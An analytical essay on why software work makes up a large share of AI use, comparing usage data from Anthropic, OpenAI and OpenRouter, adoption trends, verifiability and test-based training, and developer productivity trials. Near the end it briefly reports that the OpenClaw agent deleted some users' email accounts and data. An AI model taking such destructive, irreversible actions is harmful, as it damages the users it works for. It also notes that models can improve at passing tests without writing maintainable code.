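# Is coding's large share of AI use temporary or lasting?

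## How large is coding's share of AI use, and why do the counts disagree?

Software development makes up a much larger share of recorded AI use than of employment. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that computer and mathematical occupations make up about 4% of US jobs but account for roughly 30% of Claude use. There are two main explanations for the gap. One is that programmers started using AI earlier than most people, in which case their share will shrink as everyone else joins. The other is that coding suits current models unusually well, because the work is already digital and anyone can run a program to see whether it works. In that case the share should stay high at least until other kinds of work gain similar advantages.

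Published figures for the coding share, meaning the part of recorded AI use that is software work, vary widely. Coding makes up about 4% of messages to ChatGPT, about a third of conversations on Claude's website, and more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. (A token is the small unit of text in which a model reads and writes.) These figures mostly don't contradict each other, because they come from different products and measure different things.

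### How usage studies classify conversations

To measure how people use AI, the AI companies take a sample of chats, remove identifying details and have a language model answer fixed questions about each one. For its Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, Anthropic has Claude match each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. These tasks can be very narrow. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions one that only food science technicians do, computing the moisture or salt content of food products.

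*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, in data from November 2025. One of them, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6% of conversations. Anthropic then adds the tasks up by broad occupational group. The coding share in these reports is the share of the "computer and mathematical" group, which is mostly software work but also includes some mathematics and statistics.

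OpenAI classifies single ChatGPT messages. A model gets the user's latest message, with the earlier conversation as context, and picks the requested capability from a list that includes "computer programming". According to the documentation for its public usage data, OpenAI then merges programming, data analysis and mathematical calculation into a wider topic called "technical help". Journalists often treat technical help as a synonym for coding, which makes coding's share look somewhat larger than it is.

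Both systems classify the request, not the person making it, so a manager who asks Claude to fix a script adds to the coding share. Shares by occupation and by task can differ widely. When Anthropic surveyed its users in spring 2026, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of sessions.

### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic's first report put computer and mathematical tasks at 37.2% of Claude.ai use. The share peaked at 40% in March 2025, then fell to 36% in the report published that September and 34% in November. Since the September report, Anthropic has also covered its API, which software uses to send requests to a model. Coding makes up a larger share of API traffic than of Claude.ai use.

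| Data from | Claude.ai conversations | API records |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 37.2% | – |
| March 2025 | 40% | – |
| August 2025 | 36% | 44% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 46% |
| February 2026 | 35% (newer occupation codes) | 14% higher than in August 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | roughly 30% (Claude use in general) | – |

The February 2026 figures look inconsistent. Anthropic gives 35% for Claude.ai, one point below August's 36%, and yet writes in the same report that the category's share on Claude.ai has decreased by 18% since August. An 18% fall from 36% would leave about 29.5%. (Reading the 18% as percentage points makes things worse, since the share would have had to halve.)

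The likely explanation is in a footnote, where Anthropic notes that the 35% uses the 2019 occupation codes and earlier reports used the 2010 version. If Anthropic measured the 18% fall on one set of codes, which it would need to do for the comparison to mean much, then both statements can be true. Either the August share was about 43% under the newer codes, or the February share was about 29.5% under the older ones. On this reading, the switch of codes moved the figure by between five and seven points, more than the share had moved between any two earlier reports. So the 35% isn't comparable with the numbers above it, and coding's share of Claude.ai conversations has fallen since August, though the change of codes made it look stable.

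The API share is closer to a count of steps than a count of jobs. A 14% rise from 44% would bring coding to about half of API records, and much of the rise comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a tool that carries out multi-step work by reading files, running commands and changing code). Claude Code splits a job into many smaller API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. A debugging session that would have been one conversation on Claude.ai can therefore become many API records. Because the API and Claude.ai shares count different things, averaging them would give a number with no clear meaning.

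In June 2026 Anthropic also began classifying conversations by their main output. A classifier sorts conversations in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent product for general work, into more than 30 categories. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15%. Code and technical work of all kinds, including apps and scripts, made up about a sixth.

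The output figure is little more than half of the roughly 30% that Anthropic gives for computer and mathematical occupations. Part of the gap may exist because the output figure leaves out Claude Code. But the two measures would also classify some of the same conversations differently. A developer who asks why a database query runs slowly receives an explanation, and a team that drafts the specification for a new app receives a document. The occupational count includes both because they are software tasks, but the output count puts neither under code. The occupational figure is therefore a better guide to how much programmers rely on Claude, while the output figure is better for measuring how much code Claude produces in chat.

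### Messages to ChatGPT

ChatGPT use looks very different. In September 2025, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* introduced what the company called the largest study to date of consumer ChatGPT use. Chatterji and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and Harvard, randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025, according to the summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*. All the messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans.

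Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, slightly less than translation alone (4.5%). Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking together made up nearly 80%. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing accounted for 40% of work messages.

Programming's 4.2% share of messages is about the same as the computer and mathematical share of US jobs. That is only weak evidence that programmers aren't over-represented, because the messages come from all over the world and most have nothing to do with work. Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. If every programming message had been for work, programming would have made up about 9% of work messages using the 2024 work share, or 16% using the 2025 share. Both figures are well above 4% but far below the share on Claude.

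Technical help fell from 12% of messages to about 5% between July 2024 and July 2025, partly because work messages shrank from 47% to 27% of the total. If all technical help were for work and kept a constant share of work messages, that shift would have lowered technical help from 12% to about 7%. Some technical help is personal, so the shift probably had a smaller effect. The rest of the fall must have another cause, and OpenAI's explanation is that programmers moved to the API and to coding agents such as its Codex.

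OpenAI now updates these figures in a public dataset called Signals. The latest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from it that "coding help" has fallen to 4.6% of requests. This category is probably OpenAI's wider technical-help topic, in which case the share for programming alone is lower. For the United States, OpenAI also matches work messages to O*NET activities, as *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) describes. Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, reports that computer tasks make up 6.7% of work use by this measure, down over the year.

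The small gap between the 4.6% and the 5% of July 2025 doesn't establish that the decline has nearly stopped, because OpenAI may have revised the series between releases. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, noticed that information-seeking rises less in the new release than in earlier data, which suggests a revision. A revision could easily produce a difference of half a point. Sampling error matters less, since it would be about a tenth of a point either way with 100,000 messages a month, the sample size in the first version of Signals.

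The usage that Signals leaves out matters more than either. The dataset covers only plans that individuals manage for themselves, not company accounts or Codex, and OpenAI warns that it "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". Excluding Codex is a serious limitation for this question, because its number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues. The 4.6% covers only people who still take their technical questions to a chat window on a personal account, so OpenAI's overall coding share must be higher, by an unknown amount.

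### Tokens on OpenRouter

At the other extreme, *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter. Programming's share of token volume rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% by late November.

Coding's share of AI use can be much larger when measured in tokens than in messages, as an invented example shows. Suppose 95 people each send a chatbot 10 messages of 300 tokens. Another 5 people are developers, and each sends 10 requests of 30,000 tokens, because their tool attaches whole files of code to every request. The developers make up 5% of users and send 5% of the messages (50 of 1,000). But they use 1.5 million tokens, compared with 285,000 for everyone else combined, so coding accounts for 84% of tokens.

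More generally, if coding is a fraction *m* of messages, and coding messages are *r* times as long as the others, then coding's share of tokens is

*mr* / (*mr* + 1 − *m*).

In the example *r* is 100. On OpenRouter the ratio is much smaller, because the other users there also send long prompts. Aubakirova and colleagues found that coding requests routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens, and that programming prompts average three to four times the length of general-purpose ones. If *r* is 3 to 4, the formula converts half of all tokens to only 20% to 25% of requests. This calculation is rough because it treats a ratio of prompt lengths as if it held for whole requests, but it suggests that coding's share of requests on OpenRouter is no higher than its share of conversations on Claude.ai, even though the headline figures are "half" for OpenRouter and "a third" for Claude.ai.

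Claude's chat data have the same skew. Anthropic found that, among work conversations in chat and Cowork, building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Building one app therefore counts about as much as fifteen explanations when use is measured in tokens, but only as much as one when it is measured in conversations.

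The rise from 11% to half is the most striking trend in any of these studies, but the data behind it are fairly weak. OpenRouter began tagging requests consistently by category only in May 2025, and Aubakirova and colleagues advise treating their category results as representative of mid-2025, so the "early 2025" starting point is in doubt. The tags come from about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount. The classifier, a Google tool, receives at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, a small fraction of a 20,000-token request. When a coding agent sends the request, those characters are probably the agent's standing instructions rather than the user's question. The study also drops an "others" category from most of its analyses, which would raise the shares of the remaining categories.

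The counts also depend on whose traffic is measured. OpenRouter mainly attracts developers, and one large customer can send as many tokens as many small ones. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that high-volume enterprise users may influence particular segments. The mix also varies widely between models. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of the tokens sent to Claude, coding was about 18% for Google's models by late 2025, and roleplay and casual chat often exceeded two thirds for the Chinese company DeepSeek. Coding's overall share therefore shifts with the popularity of each model. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, programming was often over 80% of tokens until late November 2025, when some consumer apps began to offer its model for free. The mix broadened within weeks, without any programmer writing less code.

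It seems safe to conclude that coding grew quickly on OpenRouter during 2025 and became its largest category, but not that half of AI use is coding.

### Which unit to use, and what counts as coding

The most direct way to learn whether programmers are over-represented among AI users would be to count users by occupation, but hardly anyone publishes such a count. The closest is Anthropic's survey, in which roughly 30% of about 9,700 respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations. Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the period, so the survey covers only regular users who chose to respond. It also doesn't measure how much coding people do, because managers and students write software too.

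Message counts measure how often people ask for something. They work well for chat but badly for agents, because delegation reduces the number of messages without reducing the work. For example, Anthropic reports that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. If programmers delegate more than other people do, a message count will understate coding by more each year. A conversation count avoids this problem, but it gives a two-line question the same weight as a week's project.

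Token counts reflect the size of a job, and they are the right unit for computing load and, roughly, for spending. They are a poor measure of labor or value. An agent may process the same files again at every step, adding tokens each time. In Anthropic's data, token use rises with wages on average, but there are large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

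Whatever unit a count uses, it also needs a definition of coding, and those definitions differ. Suppose an accountant asks an agent for a budget spreadsheet, and the agent writes and runs a short program to build it. Anthropic's output classification should label this a spreadsheet, since that is the main product. Its occupational classification would probably label the conversation as accounting. If the work went through the API in separate calls, though, the call containing the program could well be classified as software. OpenAI's classifier goes by what the user wants, so it would most likely label the request as data analysis, which counts as technical help but not programming. On OpenRouter, the label depends on the first 1,000 characters and applies to every token in the request.

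Johnston and colleagues found that Codex use is growing fastest outside its original audience of software developers, so some of the tokens counted as programming may now come from accountants and lawyers who never look at the code.

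## Does coding's share fall as more people use AI?

If coding's share of AI use is large mainly because programmers started early, people who signed up recently should code less than people who signed up long ago. Countries where AI use has spread further should also have a lower coding share. And the share should fall in every product at roughly the same time, because people with other kinds of work are joining all of them.

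### What newer users do

The best support for the early-adopter view comes from Anthropic's data. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai conversations to 19%, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic considers this consistent with a standard adoption curve, in which early users favor a few high-value uses such as coding and later users use AI for a much wider range of tasks. The fall reversed a gradual rise in the top ten tasks' share, from 21% in January 2025 to 24% in November.

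Anthropic also compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations for people who had joined a year before and 44% for the newest users. The kinds of request whose users had, on average, been signed up longest included AI research and work with git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Newcomers were more likely to ask for haikus, sports scores or ideas for party food. The sample week overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. In June, Anthropic (2026) again found that its most recent users brought tasks from lower-paid occupations.

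All this is consistent with coding's share falling as more people use AI, but none of these figures measures that share. The requests typical of long-standing users also included revising manuscripts and raising money for startups. Those users' conversations were also slightly less concentrated than newcomers', with 20.7% going to the top ten tasks compared with 22.2%. We would expect more concentration if long-standing users were mostly programmers repeating a few coding tasks.

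Survivorship is also a problem, because Anthropic can't observe people who signed up a year ago and then quit. Early users may code more because coders are more likely to stay. If so, the newcomers who stay will also tend to be coders, and the coding share needn't fall much as they gain experience.

The rise in personal use probably reduced coding's share less than it seems to have. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations over the same months, partly because students in many countries were on winter break. Personal use rose by the same seven points, so work stayed at about 46%. Any share coding lost on Claude.ai over the winter therefore went mostly to other kinds of work, unless much of that coding was homework or hobby projects.

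### Countries with more and less AI use

In August 2025, coding made up more than half of Claude.ai use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. India's total use was only about a quarter of what its working-age population would suggest. Anthropic concluded from this and similar cases that coding tends to take a larger share of use in countries with lower adoption. But India has a large information technology industry, as Anthropic notes, so Indian users might well code a lot at any level of adoption.

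Across all countries, Anthropic found almost no relationship between coding's share and use per person, which explained only 0.7% of the variation. If there were no relationship, chance would produce a pattern at least this strong nearly four times in ten (p = 0.385). In a shorter account of the same data, Anthropic (2025) calls the trend noisy and says software development was the most common use in every country it tracked. Those countries include Australia and New Zealand, where people used Claude about four times as much as their populations would suggest.

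Even a clear downward trend would have been ambiguous, because the country data cover only Claude.ai. If programmers in rich countries moved to Claude Code sooner than programmers elsewhere, coding's share of Claude.ai use would be lower in rich countries even if people there had found no new uses for AI.

Following one country over time would be a better test. The United States is a good candidate because use there is spreading between states. The five states with the heaviest use per person fell from 30% of population-adjusted use in August 2025 to 24% in February 2026, while use across countries became slightly more concentrated. Anthropic found that the share of computer and mathematical workers in a state's workforce accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use between states, so as other states catch up, a smaller share of new users should be programmers. But many programmers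 were leaving chat for Claude Code during the same months, which could also lower coding's share of chat.

### Coding moved from chat to agents

Coding's share of Claude.ai conversations fell while its share of API traffic rose, so the prediction that it would fall everywhere at once has failed. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to coding moving from Claude.ai to the API, which includes Claude Code.

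We can't tell from the chat figures alone whether coding's share of AI use falls as more people use AI. Suppose, for example, that a chat product handles 100 conversations, 40 of them about code.

- If newcomers add 20 conversations about recipes and holidays, coding falls to 40 of 120, or 33%.
- If programmers instead take 10 of their coding conversations to an agent, coding falls to 30 of 90, which is also 33%.

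Across both products combined, though, coding's share has fallen to 33% in the first case and is still 40% in the second. We can't tell which case applies without knowing the size of each product in a common unit, and Anthropic's reports give only shares within each product. The API share can't substitute for those sizes because it is based on steps rather than jobs.

People probably both asked more simple factual questions and moved coding to the API. Anthropic gives these as the main reasons the average US wage for the tasks people brought to Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour between November and February.

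Other kinds of work are moving to agents too. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sampled 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Cowork, the company's agent for general work. Business operations made up 33.4% of sessions and content creation 16.4%. Software development made up only 8.7%, and DevOps and infrastructure (the systems that software runs on) another 7%. The low coding share is unsurprising, since programmers can use Claude Code instead. As products specialize, each one's coding share increasingly depends on whom it is for.

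### Who uses coding agents

Agents therefore need the same test as chat. Johnston and colleagues' study of Codex compares three populations: individual users on personal plans, organizational users on business plans, and OpenAI's own workers. (All six authors have OpenAI affiliations.)

A classifier separates developers from other users by labeling each request as software development, general knowledge work or personal. Each user then gets the most common label among their requests from the previous 30 days. Johnston and colleagues checked this method on a small sample of OpenAI employees, and it classed more than 90% of engineers as developers and more than 90% of sales staff as knowledge workers.

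The label describes what people do with Codex, not their jobs, so an accountant who spends a month building an app counts as a developer. For the growth figures, Johnston and colleagues labeled each person by their use in the 30 days before June 11, 2026, and applied that label to earlier months. The figures therefore show when the people labeled non-developers in that period started using Codex, not how many people were doing non-developer work at each date.

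| Population | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex share of output tokens | Growth in non-developer users since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | under 1% | 16.5% | 137-fold |
| Organizational users | 17.3% | 63.3% | 189-fold |
| OpenAI workers | almost all | 99.8% | 12-fold |

The growth figures in OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) are very high, but they start from small bases. Codex came out in April 2025 as a command-line tool, and OpenAI added desktop apps and free access only later.

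Coding's share depends on how much faster the number of non-developers grew than the number of developers. In June 2026, developers were still about two-thirds of organizational users and just under 60% of individual users, by the study's more detailed labels. If the number of developers on individual accounts had grown 50-fold since August (an invented figure), non-developers would have gone from about 20% of those users to about 41%. That would be a real broadening, but much less dramatic than "137-fold" sounds.

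Software work also remained the largest category in all three populations. The average user's requests were mostly for writing code, understanding and testing existing code, managing applications, and running the systems around them. Some of this work comes from people who aren't programmers. At OpenAI, more than a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. Some newcomers are therefore bringing coding work, although the early-adopter view expects coding's share to fall because newcomers bring other work.

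Outside OpenAI, most people in non-technical jobs have hardly started using Codex. Among organizations with good job-title data, the average engineer generated 26.8% of their tokens on Codex rather than ChatGPT, and the average legal worker only 1.9%. Yet Codex accounted for 17.6% of all the tokens that legal workers generated. Both figures can be true if a few people use Codex heavily. For example, suppose 98 of 100 legal workers never use Codex, and the other two do 95% of their work there and generate eleven times as many tokens as each of their colleagues. Codex's share then averages 1.9% per person but is about 17% of the group's total tokens.

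Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary and documents, and was instructed not to treat coding itself as a sign that someone was a programmer. About 70% of sessions had enough clues. Computer and mathematical occupations were the largest group, followed by business and finance. Among the other occupations, management, sales and legal grew fastest. Programmers' lead may be larger than this method shows, since someone working on ordinary software can leave few clues about their job.

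The work changed as well. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while data analysis and writing together doubled from about 10% to 20%. That still leaves about 80% for software in a broad sense, which includes planning changes to it and keeping it running. (The study leaves out automated use in which nobody converses with Claude, a substantial part of the total.)

People in other professions also succeeded at coding nearly as often as programmers did. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success only if there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, 29% of those by people in other professions met this standard, compared with 34% of those by people in software occupations. Because the gap is small, a sales manager who needs a small program has less reason to wait for a programmer. The spread of agents to other professions could therefore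 increase the amount of coding people do with AI, even while it lowers programmers' share of users.

### Will other firms follow OpenAI?

OpenAI's non-technical staff switched to agents quickly. Through August 2025, the average OpenAI worker generated less than 10% of their tokens with the Codex agent. By December, engineers generated more than half of theirs with it. Legal and recruiting staff still barely used it in January 2026, but their share rose to about 20% by early April and to about 75% within another month.

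Other firms may follow OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues point out that outside organizations in mid-2026 looked much like OpenAI did in the second half of 2025, with engineers well ahead of everyone else. If those organizations are six to eleven months behind OpenAI and change at the same speed, their lawyers and recruiters should make the same switch between late 2026 and early 2027.

But they might not. OpenAI puts no limits on how much AI its staff use, they know the models well, and the company ran training sessions and feedback loops during the months when the other departments switched. Johnston and colleagues argue that capability alone doesn't drive adoption, because use varies even where the same model is available. Permission matters too. In 2025 Anthropic suggested that developers lead partly because they can usually start using Claude without a complex approval process, unlike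 people in medicine, for example.

Anthropic's own staff have made a similar shift. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. But Anthropic shares most of the first AI lab's advantages, so its experience adds little evidence about how an insurer or a hospital would behave.

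Evidence from more ordinary firms suggests a slower spread. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combined surveys of workers and firms in Europe and the United States, and found that adoption is closely associated with how firms manage their personnel and whether they actively encourage AI use. Few firms are likely to push as hard as OpenAI did, so an uneven spread over several years seems more likely to me than a repeat of what happened there in April.

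### What surveys of workers add

Company data cover only people who already use that company's products, but surveys of the whole workforce show that AI use has spread well beyond programmers. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, up 10 percentage points in a year. Regular use at work is less common. In the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten employed adults had used it for work in the past week, up from about three in ten in late 2024, according to Dror Poleg's chart of the same economists' quarterly tracker.

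By these figures, programmers are at most about a tenth of the people who use AI weekly for work, even if everyone in computer and mathematical occupations (about 4% of US jobs) uses it every week. People in these occupations made up roughly 30% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, so Claude's regular users are far from typical of people who use AI at work.

Adoption still varies a lot by occupation. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that 63.5% of workers in South Korea had tried generative AI and 51.8% had used it for work. Use in the past week was highest in professional, managerial and office jobs, and much lower in service, sales and manual jobs.

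*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes US adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it, according to the St. Louis Fed's 2026 summary of the research, which has the same title. People who do very similar work often differ in whether they use AI at all, which suggests that adoption depends on more than how well AI suits the work. AI use therefore probably still has a lot of room to grow outside software.

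How much that growth lowers coding's share depends on what the new users do. Someone who starts asking a chatbot a few questions a week adds few tokens to the total. On OpenAI's individual plans, fewer than 1% of users had tried Codex in the past month, but they generated at least 16.5% of the output tokens. Coding's share of tokens will therefore fall substantially only if people in other jobs start giving agents long tasks and most of that work isn't code.

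## What makes coding suited to current models, and could other work catch up?

Whether people in other jobs start giving agents long tasks depends partly on how well agents can do them. Agents are unusually good at software, and the most common explanation is that someone can check the results easily and reliably, a property called verifiability.

### The argument from verifiability

Two AI researchers set out this argument in 2025. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. But checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing them. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

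Wei looks for five properties in a task: people agree on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A test is a small program that runs code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Code with good tests clearly has the first three properties. Without tests, code can be hard to check, and Wei notes that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. So coding's advantage depends on tests that programmers were already writing for their own reasons, while lawyers never had much reason to write anything similar for contracts.

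Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the same idea as how far an AI can "practice" a task. In a passage from November 2025 that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he asks whether the AI can start a fresh attempt, whether it can make many attempts, and whether an automatic process can score each one. A programming exercise meets all three conditions, but a negotiation with a customer fails at least the first, because the customer remembers the earlier attempt. In the same essay, which MarketNews reposted, Karpathy lists creative and strategic work among the tasks that lag behind.

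### How models learn from tests

Training on automatically checked results became a standard stage of building language models in 2025. For software, developers typically take a real bug report and a copy of the project from before anyone fixed the bug. The model makes several attempts, each ending in a patch (a set of changes to the code). A computer then runs tests the model hasn't seen to check whether each patch fixes the bug without breaking what already worked.

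*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which a patch gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. One common method then subtracts the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts pass, each success scores 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each failure scores 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with positive scores and less likely to repeat what it did in those with negative scores. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

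Nobody has to read the code, so developers can repeat this for thousands of problems. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, the method raised a small open model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, from 26% to 35%.

Wei's last two properties are harder to get. Ranking patches by the share of tests they pass can reward the wrong patch. Suppose a project has 95 tests that already pass and 5 for a new feature. A patch that changes nothing scores 95%, while one that adds the feature but breaks 10 old tests scores 90%. When Xu and colleagues trained on the raw pass rate, performance collapsed. Their own method, which ignores tests that every patch passes and gives more weight to those that few distinct patches pass, reached 38%. So even in software, turning a check into a good training signal takes research.

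### Checking during use, and other advantages

Tests also help after training, when an agent is working for a user. The agent runs its code, reads the error message, revises the code and tries again, and the user may see only the final version. In March 2026, Shopify's chief executive Tobias Lütke had an agent look for ways to speed up Liquid, the company's long-established template software. The agent ran about 120 experiments and made the code 53% faster on the benchmarks. Willison argues that this would have been impossible without the project's 974 existing tests.

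Users get the training benefit wherever they use the model, but this second benefit depends on their own project. Agents may be able to make up for missing tests by writing their own. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write tests and then revise its code using the results. The reward depends on the average of two rates: how often correct patches pass the new tests and how often incorrect ones fail them. A test that every patch passes averages 50%, however many of the patches are correct.

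Models are also trained on a great deal of public code. In October 2025 Karpathy found agents good at routine code, which is common on the internet, but unhelpful for his unusual project, nanochat. Agents' weakness on unusual code may be fading, since by March 2026 he had them running hundreds of experiments to improve nanochat's training.

Programmers also work mostly with text files, which a language model can read and change directly, and they can undo a bad change with version control. Agents doing other kinds of work can do damage that is harder to reverse. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, reports that some users of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, found it had deleted email accounts and other data.

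### What verifiability doesn't explain

Heavy use of AI for a task requires demand for the work as well as models that can do it, so being easy to check is not enough. Mathematics is at least as easy to check as coding, but few employers need proofs, and Anthropic's "computer and mathematical" category consists mostly of software work.

Writing and advice are a bigger problem for the argument, because they are hard to check and yet dominate chat. The technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of an AI-written biography of the software developer Tim Bray, with many subtle errors that only Bray would notice.

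Verifiability probably explains what people delegate better than what they ask about. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex users mostly hand over work to be done, whereas nearly half of ChatGPT prompts ask for information or advice. Suppose a task would take *h* hours by hand, that instructing an agent and checking its result take *c* hours, and that the result is usable with probability *p*. If it isn't usable, the person does the task by hand after all. Delegating then saves time on average only if

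*c* < *ph*.

If a model has a 60% chance of successfully producing a report that would take a person eight hours, using it saves time on average only if checking the result takes less than 4.8 hours. Checking every figure and source could take longer than that, while running a set of tests on code might take minutes. Chat answers are usually short enough for the user to read in full, so automatic checks matter less for them.

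There is also some evidence against this account. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers study roughly 250,000 conversations per project, and a Stanford group found that over half involved people delegating consequential tasks, most often when they wanted professional guidance in areas such as law or finance. But in almost three out of four conversations, the person decided what to do and Claude only helped, and people usually changed Claude's work before using it. So people bring Claude work that is hard to check, but they tend to stay involved in it.

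Passing tests also doesn't show that other programmers can understand the code and safely change it later. The standard reward doesn't measure clear structure or documentation unless a test covers them. In early 2025, agents could often get the main function working on large open-source projects, but typically left out important documentation or tests. Newer agents are much better, but a model can still improve at passing tests without writing code that is easier to maintain.

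### Do coding tools make developers faster?

If coding suits AI so well, developers should get more done with it. The trials disagree about whether they do.

| Developers and work | Tools | Result with AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers writing a basic web server | Early GitHub Copilot | 56% faster |
| 96 Google engineers, one complex task | Google's internal tools, 2024 | about 21% less time (wide interval) |
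| 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third firm, ordinary work | Code completion | 26% more tasks completed (about 6% to 46%) |
| 16 open-source developers, own projects | Mainly Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) |
| 10 of those developers again | Agents, from August 2025 | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| 47 new open-source developers | Agents, from August 2025 | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

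*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which AI unexpectedly slowed developers down. Sixteen developers defined 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Using AI increased the time tasks took by 19%. The developers had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

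The delegation formula may explain how this could happen. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. If we crudely treat that share as the chance of success on a whole task, then to save time, prompting, waiting and reviewing had to take less than 44% of the time needed to do the task by hand. The developers knew their code very well, so they worked quickly by hand. The projects also averaged more than a million lines and relied on unwritten conventions.

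The positive results come from quite different settings. A basic web server is a small, self-contained task with many public examples. In the Google trial, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave everyone the same realistic assignment, so few participants would have had years of experience with that code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues, who combined the experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and the third firm, found larger gains among less experienced developers. They also measured completed tasks by counting pull requests (proposed changes to a project), while the METR trial measured time on tasks fixed in advance.

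Better tools probably explain much of the change since early 2025, but the follow-up can't show how much. METR (2026) had trouble finding developers who would do half their work without AI, and had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand, and AI probably helps most on those tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so the time spent on a task is hard to define. METR thinks its estimates are likely lower bounds on the speedup, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, although both of the follow-up's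 intervals include zero.

Lines of code would be a bad substitute for these measurements. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work but took longer to finish, so counting lines would have shown a large gain. Counting pull requests has a similar weakness, because people can split the same work into smaller pieces.

The same problem affects claims about AI companies. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, assuming the new code is as good as the old, though others at METR disagree. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

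Heavy use also doesn't show that AI saves time. Coding's share of Claude.ai conversations peaked at 40% in March 2025, during a trial in which experienced developers, mostly using Claude models, worked more slowly with AI than without it. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be reason enough to keep using it.

### Why AI companies put coding first

Coding's lead is partly the AI companies' own choice. In April 2026 Karpathy said coding models had improved so much because the work is verifiable and because its higher value to business customers leads the companies to put the largest part of their teams on it. There is clear demand for these models. Kahn reports that Codex's weekly users more than tripled, to 1.6 million, within about a month of a new model's release in February 2026.

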